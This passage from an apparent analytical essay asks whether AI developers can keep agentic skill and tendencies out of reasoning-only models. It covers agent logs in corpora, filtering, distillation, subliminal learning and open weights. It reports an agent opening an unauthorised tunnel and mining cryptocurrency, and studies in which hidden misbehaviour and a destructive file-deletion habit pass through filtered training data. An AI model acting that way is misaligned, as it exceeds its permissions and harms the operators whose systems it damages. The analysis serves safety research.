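Other evidence suggests that practice with tools teaches something that ordinary reasoning doesn't. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), success on scientific tasks with tools kept rising, with some fluctuations, as training trajectories were added, while performance without tools soon levelled off. Agent training also doesn't reliably improve reasoning. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.91 points lower on a science test after it was trained to imitate agent runs.

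Agency is most plausibly several skills. Diagnosis and repair come largely with reasoning, and a developer that wants a good reasoner cannot leave them out. Calling tools at the right moment and relying on what they actually return seem to need separate training.

### The likely size of the residual gap

None of these experiments measures the residual gap directly. Even Yandex's checkpoint without tool-use data was trained on a large web corpus that may have included some agent logs. The gap in Yandex's cleaner comparison persisted after substantial agent training, which suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain it, but without figures it could be 2 points or 20. The 3-point effect that Singhal and colleagues found in agent-trained models is at the small end of that range, and a gap measured after only brief adaptation could well be larger.

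The known flaws in the evidence bias it in different directions. Hidden agentic data in a supposedly clean base model would help that model and make the gap between it and agent-trained models look too small. Testing small models may make the gap look too large, if a bigger reasoning model can work out what a small one has to learn from examples. *Computation, Not Memory* found a sharp improvement between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in agents that reasoned, and only gradual improvement in those that didn't. Yandex's and Moonshot's models are much bigger, but the effects of agentic data and reasoning are hardest to separate in those experiments.

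Testing a model after very little adaptation can also exaggerate the gap. With no agent fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev's final version did worse as an agent than the version before it, but fine-tuning on a few trajectories reversed the order. Yang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had tied the final version too closely to its single-question format. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) raises a related possibility, that agent training mainly teaches a model to attempt tasks and submit something a grader can mark. Its experiment can't settle this, because the training explicitly encouraged tool use and normal completion. If agent training does mainly teach this, most of the gap is a difference in propensity, and a modest number of examples could close it.

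Premise 4 of the argument that the exclusion is symbolic therefore can't rest on reasoning alone. A model trained only in reasoning seems to have much of the competence an agent needs, but it still has to learn to act, either from an outsider who deliberately teaches it or from material already in the developer's training data.

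## Agent records in web text, code and public datasets

A pure reasoner could learn some agent skills from its own developer's training data, even if the developer never deliberately added agent trajectories. Coding agents now work in public repositories, their users post logs, and researchers publish datasets of agent runs. A developer that collects web text and code will collect some of these records too. Whether it collects enough to affect the model depends on how many records there are and how many a model needs.

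### How the records get in

Agent records are easiest to measure in code because many coding agents sign their commits, the saved changes that make up a repository's history. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that in the projects it followed, AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made half of the roughly 1.77 million commits in the paper's tally of identifiable agents.

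Surveys of whole projects give larger percentages. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate of 22–29% for February 2026. But a project counts whether agents contributed to a few of its commits or most of them, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much of the code agents wrote. *Agentic Much?* (2026) treats how widely agents are used and how much they contribute as separate questions.

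The commit figures also describe new activity, whereas a training corpus holds code from many years, most of it written before coding agents existed. As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 1.77 million commits adds between 112 and 416 lines, the average additions by two models tested in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, and each line takes ten tokens. The commits would then contain about 2 to 7 billion tokens, or between 0.01% and 0.04% of a corpus of 17.5 trillion tokens, which is slightly larger than the one used to train the largest K2-Horizon model. Including unsigned commits would raise that share. The agents' share of new commits also roughly quadrupled in three months, so a corpus collected in 2027 could contain far more agent-written code.

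A commit normally shows only the finished change, without the failed attempts that led to it. A pull request preserves more, because it includes reviewers' comments and the commits its author made in response. Agents made nearly a million pull requests in popular repositories in 2025, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* Such records are easy to turn into training data for an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an open agent model called ROME, describes treating each review comment as feedback and the next commit as the response, then joining these pairs into one long sequence. ROME's developers did this on purpose, but a developer that simply stores each pull request's comments and commits in chronological order would end up with much the same data.

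Agents also leave working notes. The harness that runs ROME keeps a to-do file where the agent tracks its plans, open issues and next steps across sessions. If a user commits that file with the code, anyone who copies the repository also gets those notes.

Published transcripts can record entire runs, including ones that went badly. During reinforcement learning, the agent ROME opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside machine and used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no task called for either. The developers responded by building training examples free of such behaviour. A developer that scrapes other people's logs gets no such screening, so its model may learn bad tendencies along with the skill.

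Trajectory datasets are the most concentrated source of agent records. Toucan-1.5M contains 1.5 million synthetic examples of tool use, and NVIDIA publishes several collections of agent data under the Nemotron name. The number of examples is a poor guide to a dataset's size because trajectories vary widely in length. The mathematics trajectories behind *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small Tencent model, average about 14,500 tokens, while successful runs on the office tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* typically take 80,000 to 100,000. A million runs of those lengths would total about 15 to 100 billion tokens, so a crawler that copied one large dataset could collect more agentic text than all the signed commits contain.

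Synthetic text is the hardest to recognise, because developers can recast agent trajectories as other kinds of data. *TRAJLONG* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns agent runs into reading exercises, which present material from a run and ask the model to find a passage, combine several sources or work out what a file contained after a series of edits. A supplier could honestly describe these exercises as long-context question answering, and a buyer might never learn that they came from agents. The Youtu-LLM team did almost the reverse for some of its data, starting from finished academic papers and court decisions and using their citations to construct searches that could have led to those documents.

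### How much agentic text makes a difference

Several teams have trained models on large amounts of agentic text before fine-tuning and reported how much they used. Youtu-LLM has about 2 billion parameters, and its last stage before post-training used 340 billion tokens, around 60% of them from trajectories. The team tracked the model's progress on APTBench, a set of agent-related questions that a model can answer without fine-tuning. The average score rose by over 6% in total, roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and much of the gain came in the first 34 billion tokens.

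The team then gave the same post-training to versions of the model with and without this stage. The version with it resolved 17.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12.4% for the version without it, but did slightly worse on a function-calling test. The version without it apparently skipped the whole stage, including the 40% of ordinary data, so part of the difference may come simply from more training.

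Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with AgentFounder, a 30-billion-parameter research agent built on a Qwen base model. They made much of their data without a working tool. For one kind, a model read a question and wrote a plan and a first tool call, which nobody executed. For another, they took each step of a real run, listed other actions the agent might have chosen, and wrote text in which the original action is selected.

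The researchers trained models with between 0 and 315 billion tokens of this material. After fine-tuning, the share of agent tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 54.2% with none of the material to 62.2% with all of it. The first 15 billion tokens accounted for 3.8 of those 8 percentage points, and the next 300 billion accounted for the other 4.2, or about one point per doubling.

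Su and colleagues also measured how well the models fitted the fine-tuning demonstrations. The final loss was 0.8656 without the agentic stage and 0.7953 with the full agentic stage, so the geometric average probability of the correct next token rose from about 42% to about 45%. Some of this improvement may come from earlier exposure to similar data, as the agentic stage included trajectories discarded from earlier rounds of fine-tuning.

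ROME was trained on about 500 billion tokens of structured software tasks and other reasoning data, then on about 300 billion tokens of trajectories. Strong models such as Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude generated the trajectories, so one developer's agents were already supplying training data for another's on a large scale. The finished model resolved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but only after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a much smaller amount of trajectory data than the team chose might have worked nearly as well.

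These quantities make it possible to work out what a given level of contamination would mean. If a corpus has $N$ tokens and a share $s$ of them is agentic, the dose is

$$D = sN.$$

For a corpus of 17.5 trillion tokens, this gives:

| Agentic share of the corpus | Agentic tokens | Relative to ROME's 300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.75 billion | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 17.5 billion | 6% |
| 1% | 175 billion | 58% |
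| 2% | 350 billion | 117% |

If 0.1% of the corpus is agentic text, it contains more such text than the 15 billion tokens that produced almost half of AgentFounder's gain. At 2%, it contains more than any of the three teams used. At first sight, this strongly supports premise 4, that the agentic text that gets into the corpus is enough to make the model an effective agent.

I don't think the evidence supports the premise nearly that strongly, because both controlled comparisons went on to fine-tune every model as an agent. The remaining gains were mostly in single figures, even after more than 300 billion tokens of deliberate training. They look like the gap left after a long adaptation rather than a brief one. They suggest that leaked agentic text would give a head start to someone who later converts the model into an agent, but they don't show that the text alone would produce a working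 agent.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of the dose

All three teams supplied their agentic text late in training and in concentrated form. The Youtu-LLM team saw larger gains when trajectories came after general training on long passages, perhaps because the model could then connect events far apart. Agent logs in a web crawl, by contrast, are scattered throughout pretraining, and trillions of tokens of other text may follow them.

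Pretraining also tends to cut long records into pieces. Su and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same 50 billion tokens, one that cut some of the longest examples off at 32,000 tokens and one with a second stage that kept them whole. On BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research, the model scored 31.4% with the shortened examples and 35.5% with the whole ones. The 8,000-token passages common in pretraining are shorter still, and would hold a tenth or less of a typical successful agent run on office tasks.

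The quality of agent records also varies. About half of the first steps that Su and colleagues generated were wrong, but after filtering, 82% of those they kept were correct. Peng and colleagues found that trajectories recast as reading exercises worked better than the same number of tokens of raw trajectories. Logs scraped from the web would not have been filtered or recast in these ways, and much of their text is repetitive. In the software tests of *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, 22.5% of the information the original model retrieved was material it had already looked up. Copies of one dataset on several sites would inflate the count further unless the developer removed the duplicates.

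For these reasons, 17.5 billion scattered tokens would probably do less than the first 15 billion did for AgentFounder. But an amount that would have little effect in pretraining can matter a great deal in fine-tuning. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* used only 3,000 trajectories in its imitation stage, all generated by the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. At the typical lengths the paper reports, they contain some 240 to 300 million tokens, or about a thousandth of ROME's amount. Reinforcement learning followed, and the resulting agent was considerably better. A developer should therefore check the data for its last training stages much more carefully than the early web crawl.

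### Skill that carries over between fields

The same experiment is the best evidence here on whether removing coding trajectories would be enough. Its 363 training tasks covered spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and similar work, and none involved software engineering. Yet the trained model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to software repositories, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

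After training, the model also worked differently on the software tasks. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added far fewer lines of code. Checking work before declaring it finished is as useful for a spreadsheet as for a program, so it makes sense that a habit learned on one would carry over to the other.

The evidence is modest, though, because it comes from one training run without a significance test, and the experiment can't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. The office tasks included some work in a terminal, which makes the gain on Terminal-Bench less surprising. The starting model was already a fairly capable agent, and a pure reasoner might transfer less. Still, a developer that removed coding logs but kept records of agents doing office work would be taking a risk, and it would be safer to remove trajectories from every field.

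### What a filter can remove

Explicit trajectories are fairly easy to recognise because their tool calls and outputs often carry standard field names and markers. A program could find most of them, and could also drop commits that carry an agent's signature. *Agent or Human?* (2026) concerns the commits that have no signature. An agent's finished function can look exactly like a competent programmer's, so finding it would take statistical tests, which may give wrong results.

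It helps the exclusion that the material that is hardest to detect is also, in one respect, the least instructive. A finished function doesn't show a model how to respond when a test fails. (Whether ordinary-looking text can pass on an agent's hidden tendencies is a separate question, and a filter that looks for visible trajectories could not rule it out.)

Recast material is a more serious problem because it can teach agentic skill without looking like a trajectory. Su and colleagues' plans stop at the first tool call, so no action depends on the result of an earlier one. Yet training on 50 billion tokens of these plans and related reasoning text raised the fine-tuned model's score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp from 29.8% to 37.0%. A filter that removed only complete runs would have kept all of this text. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, each kind of reading exercise improved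 the 14-billion-parameter model on all 12 agent benchmarks. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the model without the exercises was also trained on 30 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text.

A developer could block much of this material by asking suppliers how they made their data and refusing anything derived from agent runs. If a filter works only from the text, making it strict enough to catch more agentic text would also remove people's terminal sessions, build logs and debugging tutorials, which a model needs to reason well about software. Even a filter that caught 95% of 17.5 billion tokens would miss 875 million, about three times the amount in the 3,000 office trajectories. Those remaining tokens would probably have much less effect, though, if they were spread across a whole pretraining corpus.

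Premise 3, that a developer using modern data cannot keep agentic material out, is correct if it means excluding every agent log. But the largest amounts would come from trajectory datasets and synthetic text, and a developer has considerable control over whether it uses those. Agent-written commits that it can't easily identify are a much smaller source for now, and a model would learn less about acting from them.

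### Training only on older text

A developer could avoid most of the filtering problem by using only text from before agents were common. The census of repositories dates the first commits by Devin, an early coding agent, to December 2024. GitHub opened its Copilot coding agent to public preview in May 2025, according to a notice cited in *Agent or Human?*. A cut-off at the end of 2023 would fall about a year before Devin's first commits, although some experimental agents are older. The developer should use copies of the web and of code repositories saved before the cut-off, because people can edit old pages later or put false dates on commits.

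Most obviously, the model wouldn't know about later scientific results, laws or security flaws, and it would recommend software functions that no longer exist. Users could paste in current documents, or the developer could attach a search engine that retrieves them for each question. Either would help with isolated facts but wouldn't fully replace training when a whole field has changed.

The developer would also lose synthetic text from recent agent-trained models. This would matter more if its training recipe relied heavily on synthetic text, as the K2 Team's did. In *Youtu-LLM*, only about 500 billion of the 8.7 trillion tokens in the general pool were synthetic, so a small model, at least, can do without large amounts. An older model could rewrite old text without introducing newer agents' behavior, though it would probably do this less well.

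As a compromise, a developer could take most of its web text and code from old copies and add newer material only from selected sources, such as journals, official documentation and published standards. This would restore much of the knowledge missing from the old copies, and there would be little enough newer material to check carefully, though agents may have helped write some of it.

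## What a model learns from an agent-trained teacher

The data version of the exclusion lets a developer train on an agent's mathematics solutions, as long as the agent wrote them with its tools switched off. The student might still pick up some of the teacher's skill as an agent, or some of its tendencies, such as a readiness to take drastic steps nobody asked for. The evidence on skill is very different from the evidence on tendencies.

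### How a student learns from an agent's runs

To pass on an agent's skill, developers train the student model on records of the agent at work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for coding agents.

1. The teacher attempts many software tasks in a harness, which records each run. Slinko and colleagues used a public collection of about 25,000 runs.
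2. A program tests the teacher's final code and discards the runs that failed. In this collection 39% had succeeded, and the team sampled 5,000 of those.
3. The student reads each run from the beginning and learns to predict the teacher's next action, one token at a time. It also reads what the tools returned, but it doesn't learn to predict that.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j}\right),$$

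where $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$th token of the action at step $t$ of run $\tau$, and $h_t$ is the history up to that step. Observations appear only in the history, so the student learns how to respond to a failed test and not how to make one up.

The student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, went from resolving 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified to 30.9% after training on successful runs. (The 7.0% figure comes from another team's test of the same model in the same harness.) Slinko and colleagues also trained copies on 5,000 failed runs, and these averaged 28.5%. Choosing successes over failures therefore added only about 2 points to a gain of more than 20. The small difference is less surprising given that a critic model classified 93% of the steps in the failed runs as productive or at least harmless. When the team combined both sets and skipped the loss on the harmful steps in the failed runs,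 the score reached 32.2%. If a developer finds agent logs in its data, even the failed ones can therefore make its model a better agent.

Because errors compound, imitation works less well as tasks get longer. Suppose that, in situations the teacher's runs cover, the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, it gets every step after its first departure wrong. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, give the resulting upper limit on the expected number of extra errors over $H$ steps:

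$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.45 errors over 10 steps and 49.5 over 100. They propose letting the student attempt the task and having the teacher correct only its earliest mistake before the student continues. Under their assumptions, training on these corrected runs lowers the limit to $H\varepsilon$, or one error over 100 steps. They report that, with reinforcement learning added, a 7-billion-parameter student closed the gap with its 72-billion-parameter teacher. This method requires the student to act, because the teacher needs mistakes to correct.

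An agent's knowledge can be passed on without training. Luo and colleagues count it as distillation when a student agent keeps that knowledge in reusable objects, such as written skill descriptions, or in its harness. In their software example, someone removes the repository-specific details from a teacher's run and keeps the general debugging strategy. A customer could give such a strategy to an excluded model as a page of instructions, and no decision about training would prevent it.

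Mathematics solutions contain no such runs and should mainly make the student a better reasoner. This assumes that the developer switched off the teacher's tools. A teacher with a code interpreter may write a program, read its output and write another in response, which makes the solution a trajectory. Even solutions written without tools might affect the student in other ways, because models can acquire traits that their training text doesn't visibly contain.

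### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is instructed to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards replies that contain anything but correctly formatted numbers, and a student model trains on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

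The effect can be large. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of Cloud and colleagues' owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through computer code and through written reasoning about mathematics. Teachers they had fine-tuned to misbehave in general passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with unpleasant associations. General misbehaviour is much closer than a love of owls to the tendencies that worry supporters of the exclusion.

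Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small amount $\delta$. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error, its parameters change by

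$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Whatever the input was about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves it a little closer. A student that starts from different parameters has no such guarantee. The calculation doesn't show how much of any particular trait comes across, and the later experiments disagree about exactly that.

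Numbers are an artificial kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model scored each paraphrase and filtered out any that strayed from the original meaning. The researchers then trained a student, also GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gains for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

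The gain for dolphins was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. A developer can't count on removing a trait by checking what the text means, or by asking the teacher to write text that contradicts the trait. Other ways of finding the text that transmits a trait have also done badly. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how strongly each training token influenced a trait. Training on only the least influential tokens sometimes transmitted as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

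Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a developer's use of mathematics answers. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. Students from the same base model then trained on the solutions, after a filter had removed explicit mentions of the trait. The students' preferences for animals related to the teacher's favourite rose more than their preferences for unrelated ones. The same pattern appeared in all 30 settings, which also covered colours, cities and other kinds of text. In three-quarters of the cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. If tendencies to act transfer similarly, a test for one of the teacher's habits could miss a related habit in the student.

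### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Most of the experiments on open models used a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves each matrix of the model's original parameters, $W_0$, as it is and learns a correction made of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

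Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the correction learned in training. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, this rose to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. Their explanation is that a correction of moderate rank reproduces the teacher's numbers through a shortcut that happens to be linked to the teacher's preference.

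The effect also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in half its answers when given the standard opening instruction it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Much of the learned preference was tied to the word "Qwen" in that instruction. When the researchers trained with no instruction, the preference depended instead on the formatting markers that surround every message, and vanished when they were removed. The researchers found almost no effect in Llama 3.1.

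These results are reassuring for a developer that adds an agent's mathematics solutions to pretraining, because pretraining updates every parameter and the text often has no chat formatting. They are less reassuring for supervised fine-tuning, where the same formatting appears in training and in use, although a large developer has the compute to update every parameter there too.

The paper's title claims more than its experiments support, though. The experiments covered favourite animals, trees and bands, but not the general misbehaviour that Cloud and colleagues transmitted. The strongest and most consistent results in the original paper came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Zhao and Zhong found their clusters in Llama 3.1 as well, by measuring changes in the probabilities of answers instead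 of counting animals in the model's replies. Small shifts may therefore occur that Nief and colleagues' measure would barely register. The calculation about shared starting points also holds for full fine-tuning, so the student presumably still moves towards the teacher, but it doesn't seem to move far enough, or in the right direction, to change its favourite animal.

### A teacher that deletes things

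*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested what a model does rather than what it says, such as which animal it names as its favourite. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or closing an account was the right response, until it had a strong habit of taking such actions. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as recording test results. The researchers discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

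The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a milder action. Over 1,500 trials, it chose destruction first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the prompt forbade destruction, students almost always obeyed.

The experiment included other pairs of models:

| Teacher and student | Student before training | After training, mean | Each of three training runs |
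|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

Larger Qwen models that learned from teachers of their own kind also showed it. The rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 6.6% to 22.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

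Some of these increases come from the teacher's style rather than its habit. The teacher's plans were terse and usually committed to a single action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes commit to a destructive one. To measure that effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks but swapped every destructive tool for a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the student of another control teacher trained on random harmless tasks.

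The researchers then let the students inspect files and accounts before acting, and carried out the actions the students chose. Both control students chose destruction first about 5% of the time, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the biased teacher's student did so 24.9% of the time. By the end of its attempts, the biased teacher's student had irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of them, compared with 11.2% for the reversible-tool teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model. This is the paper's best evidence that a tendency to act, and not just a style of writing, passed through filtered data.

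Whether the tendency passes between model families is much less clear. The Qwen student's destructive choices rose by 9.3 points, but one of its three runs ended well below where it started. The controls used only Llama, and the teacher with harmless practice still produced a rise of about 15 points. A smaller test with shell commands gave a stronger result. A Llama teacher that chose `chmod`, which changes file permissions, as its first command in 95% of tasks raised a Qwen student's rate of doing so from 0% to 45%. But that test had only 20 tasks and also lacked a Qwen control student.

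The three runs in the first row range from 8.8% to 59.8%, so their average of 35.5% is very uncertain. The standard deviation is 25.6 points, which gives a standard error of about 15 points. The 1,500 trials do little to reduce this because most of the variation is between training runs, and there were only three. In another test, a language model checked the 1,200 filtered plans and removed one. The student that had scored 8.8% scored 27.8% after it was retrained without that plan. Removing one plan probably didn't cause all of that change, and the result mainly shows how unstable the training was.

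The findings of Nief and colleagues don't fully explain those of Dang and colleagues, even though Dang and colleagues used LoRA for every model. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1, which showed the largest effect in Dang and colleagues' experiments, so the two papers may not be studying the same mechanism. In the deletion experiment, the training data and the test both consisted of plans for using tools, and both prompts listed the available tools, including destructive ones. The student could have learned something about how to choose between tools from the plans, whose wording differed measurably between the biased teacher and its control. The filter may also have supplied a clue, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the remaining tasks were no longer a neutral selection. Heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the effect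 persisted in larger models whose filters removed little. Dang and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning, so their paper doesn't show whether the habit would survive it.

The paper calls its training examples trajectories, but in the main experiment each was a single plan, averaging about 11 words, and no tool was run. The examples therefore resemble the reasoning-only data that a developer refusing to train agents might use more than the term suggests. But they were still plans for using tools, and a student trained on algebra would have had much less relevant information to learn from.

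### Habits and competence

Even if a student can inherit a habit through filtered text, it may not be able to inherit an agent's skill. A student that deletes files instead of archiving them has changed how it chooses between two things it could already do. A long repair takes many different responses, each suited to what has just happened. The model has to revert a change that broke something else, read the log if the error is unclear, and stop once the full test suite passes.

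Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to be destructive mainly when a certain phrase appeared in the task. The teacher learned this, but its students were no more destructive on tasks with the phrase than on tasks without it. This teacher had seen only half as many destructive examples, so the failure may reflect weaker training. Still, it suggests that a rule like "do this when you see that" is harder to pass on than a general leaning, and long-horizon competence consists largely of such rules. The students of the deletion teacher also scored about the same as the original model on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. By comparison, Slinko and colleagues' student more than quadrupled its score on real software issues after training on 5,000 visible runs.

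Training a reasoner on an agent's mathematics answers is therefore unlikely to make it an effective agent, and those answers give premise 4 little support. A more realistic worry is that the reasoner picks up one of the agent's tendencies. The tendency need not be useful, and a customer who puts the reasoner in a harness might be the first to discover it.

### Inkling and its teacher

Inkling, a large open-weight model that Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, shows how readily one developer's model can learn from another's. Thinking Machines says it trained the model from scratch. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both statements can be true, because "from scratch" means the company didn't start from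 anyone else's parameters, and a model trained that way can still use data generated by other models.

The teacher was certainly an agent, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents it as a model for "general-purpose agentic intelligence". According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Thinking Machines began post-training by fine-tuning Inkling on synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

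Thinking Machines deliberately trained Inkling as an agent, in several harnesses and with randomly varied tools, so it isn't an example of leakage. Its results also don't show how much it learned from Kimi K2.5. In the company's own comparison, the two models are nearly level on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.6% for Inkling and 76.8% for Kimi, while Inkling leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 63.8% to 51.3%. The models didn't all run in the same harness, but given the 12-point lead, Inkling probably learned a good deal from sources other than Kimi. Inkling also scored 78.0% on a test of refusing dangerous requests, where Kimi scored 54.1%. If Inkling picked up Kimi's greater tendency to comply, later safety training seems to have removed much of it.

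A developer that excludes agent training could limit its use of Kimi K2.5 to mathematics solutions written with the tools switched off. Subliminal learning has been easiest to produce when the teacher and student share a base model and when the student is trained with LoRA. The developer would avoid both conditions if it trained all the parameters of a model it had built itself. A company that sells agents and also wants a pure reasoner faces more risk, because its own agent is the obvious teacher and the two models would probably share a base. It would do better to generate the solutions with a copy of the model saved before agent training began, or to buy them from another company.

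None of these experiments trained a student on an agent's mathematics solutions and then observed its behavior in a harness. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a base model as an agent and give another copy more training in reasoning. Both copies would solve the same problems without tools, and fresh students would train on each set of solutions, some with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning. The researchers would then compare how well the students work as agents after a brief adaptation, and how often they do things nobody asked for. They would need many more than three training runs. If the results varied as much as in the deletion experiment, they would need about 26 runs per condition to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

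## Open weights and the cost of turning a reasoner into an agent

A developer that starts from another company's published weights inherits any agent training that shaped them. It has more control if it trains on another company's text, because it can choose which text to use. A developer's refusal to train agents is also less effective if it publishes its own model's weights, because anyone with the hardware can then train that model to be an agent.

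### What a starting model brings with it

Developers often start from published weights because pretraining takes most of the computing. Kimi-Dev and AgentFounder both began as Qwen base models. Suppose a company downloads a published model that was trained on agent trajectories, trains it further in mathematics and sells it as a pure reasoner. The company could truthfully say that it never trained on trajectories itself, but its model might still be a good agent.

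Choosing a "base" model doesn't avoid the problem, as Yandex's AliceAI model shows. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), a team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University reports that, after pretraining, it trained its model on whole code repositories, then on synthetic reasoning, then on long documents together with "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories". All of this came before fine-tuning, so a copy saved at that point could pass for a base model.

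Some developers disclose more about this kind of training than others. The GLM-4.5 team mentions the trajectories in describing the stage but doesn't give an amount. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) mentions agentic trajectories in mid-training and gives the size of the stages as 500 billion tokens in passages of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, plus 40 billion in passages of 256,000. Singhal and colleagues complain that most reports describe mid-training only in outline. Their examples include Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose developers recommend combining pull requests with agent trajectories but don't explain exactly how.

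Those are technical reports, and someone choosing a model to download may read only its model card, the short page published with the weights. The card for *talkie-1930-coder*, published by the user ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the starting model, the dataset, the number of trajectories and the number of training steps, but it covers only the last stage of training. To learn about earlier stages, a reader has to look up the starting model's card, and then the card of whatever that model started from. If one developer along the way left out its mid-training, the reader won't find out about it.

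The files contain a few clues. LogicStar, a company that builds coding agents, notes that Qwen2.5-Coder has no native tool-calling tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for marking a tool call. Their absence suggests that the model had little training with tools. Tests of descent may show which model another one came from, but not how the ancestor was trained. Running the model in a harness isn't a reliable check either, since an unfamiliar format alone may cause a poor score.

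### LIMI and its 78 examples

An experiment from September 2025 seems to show that a few examples can do much more than that. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 78 trajectories and concluded that "machine autonomy emerges not from data abundance but from strategic curation". If 78 examples could turn any good reasoner into an agent, leaving agent training out of an open-weight model would achieve almost nothing.

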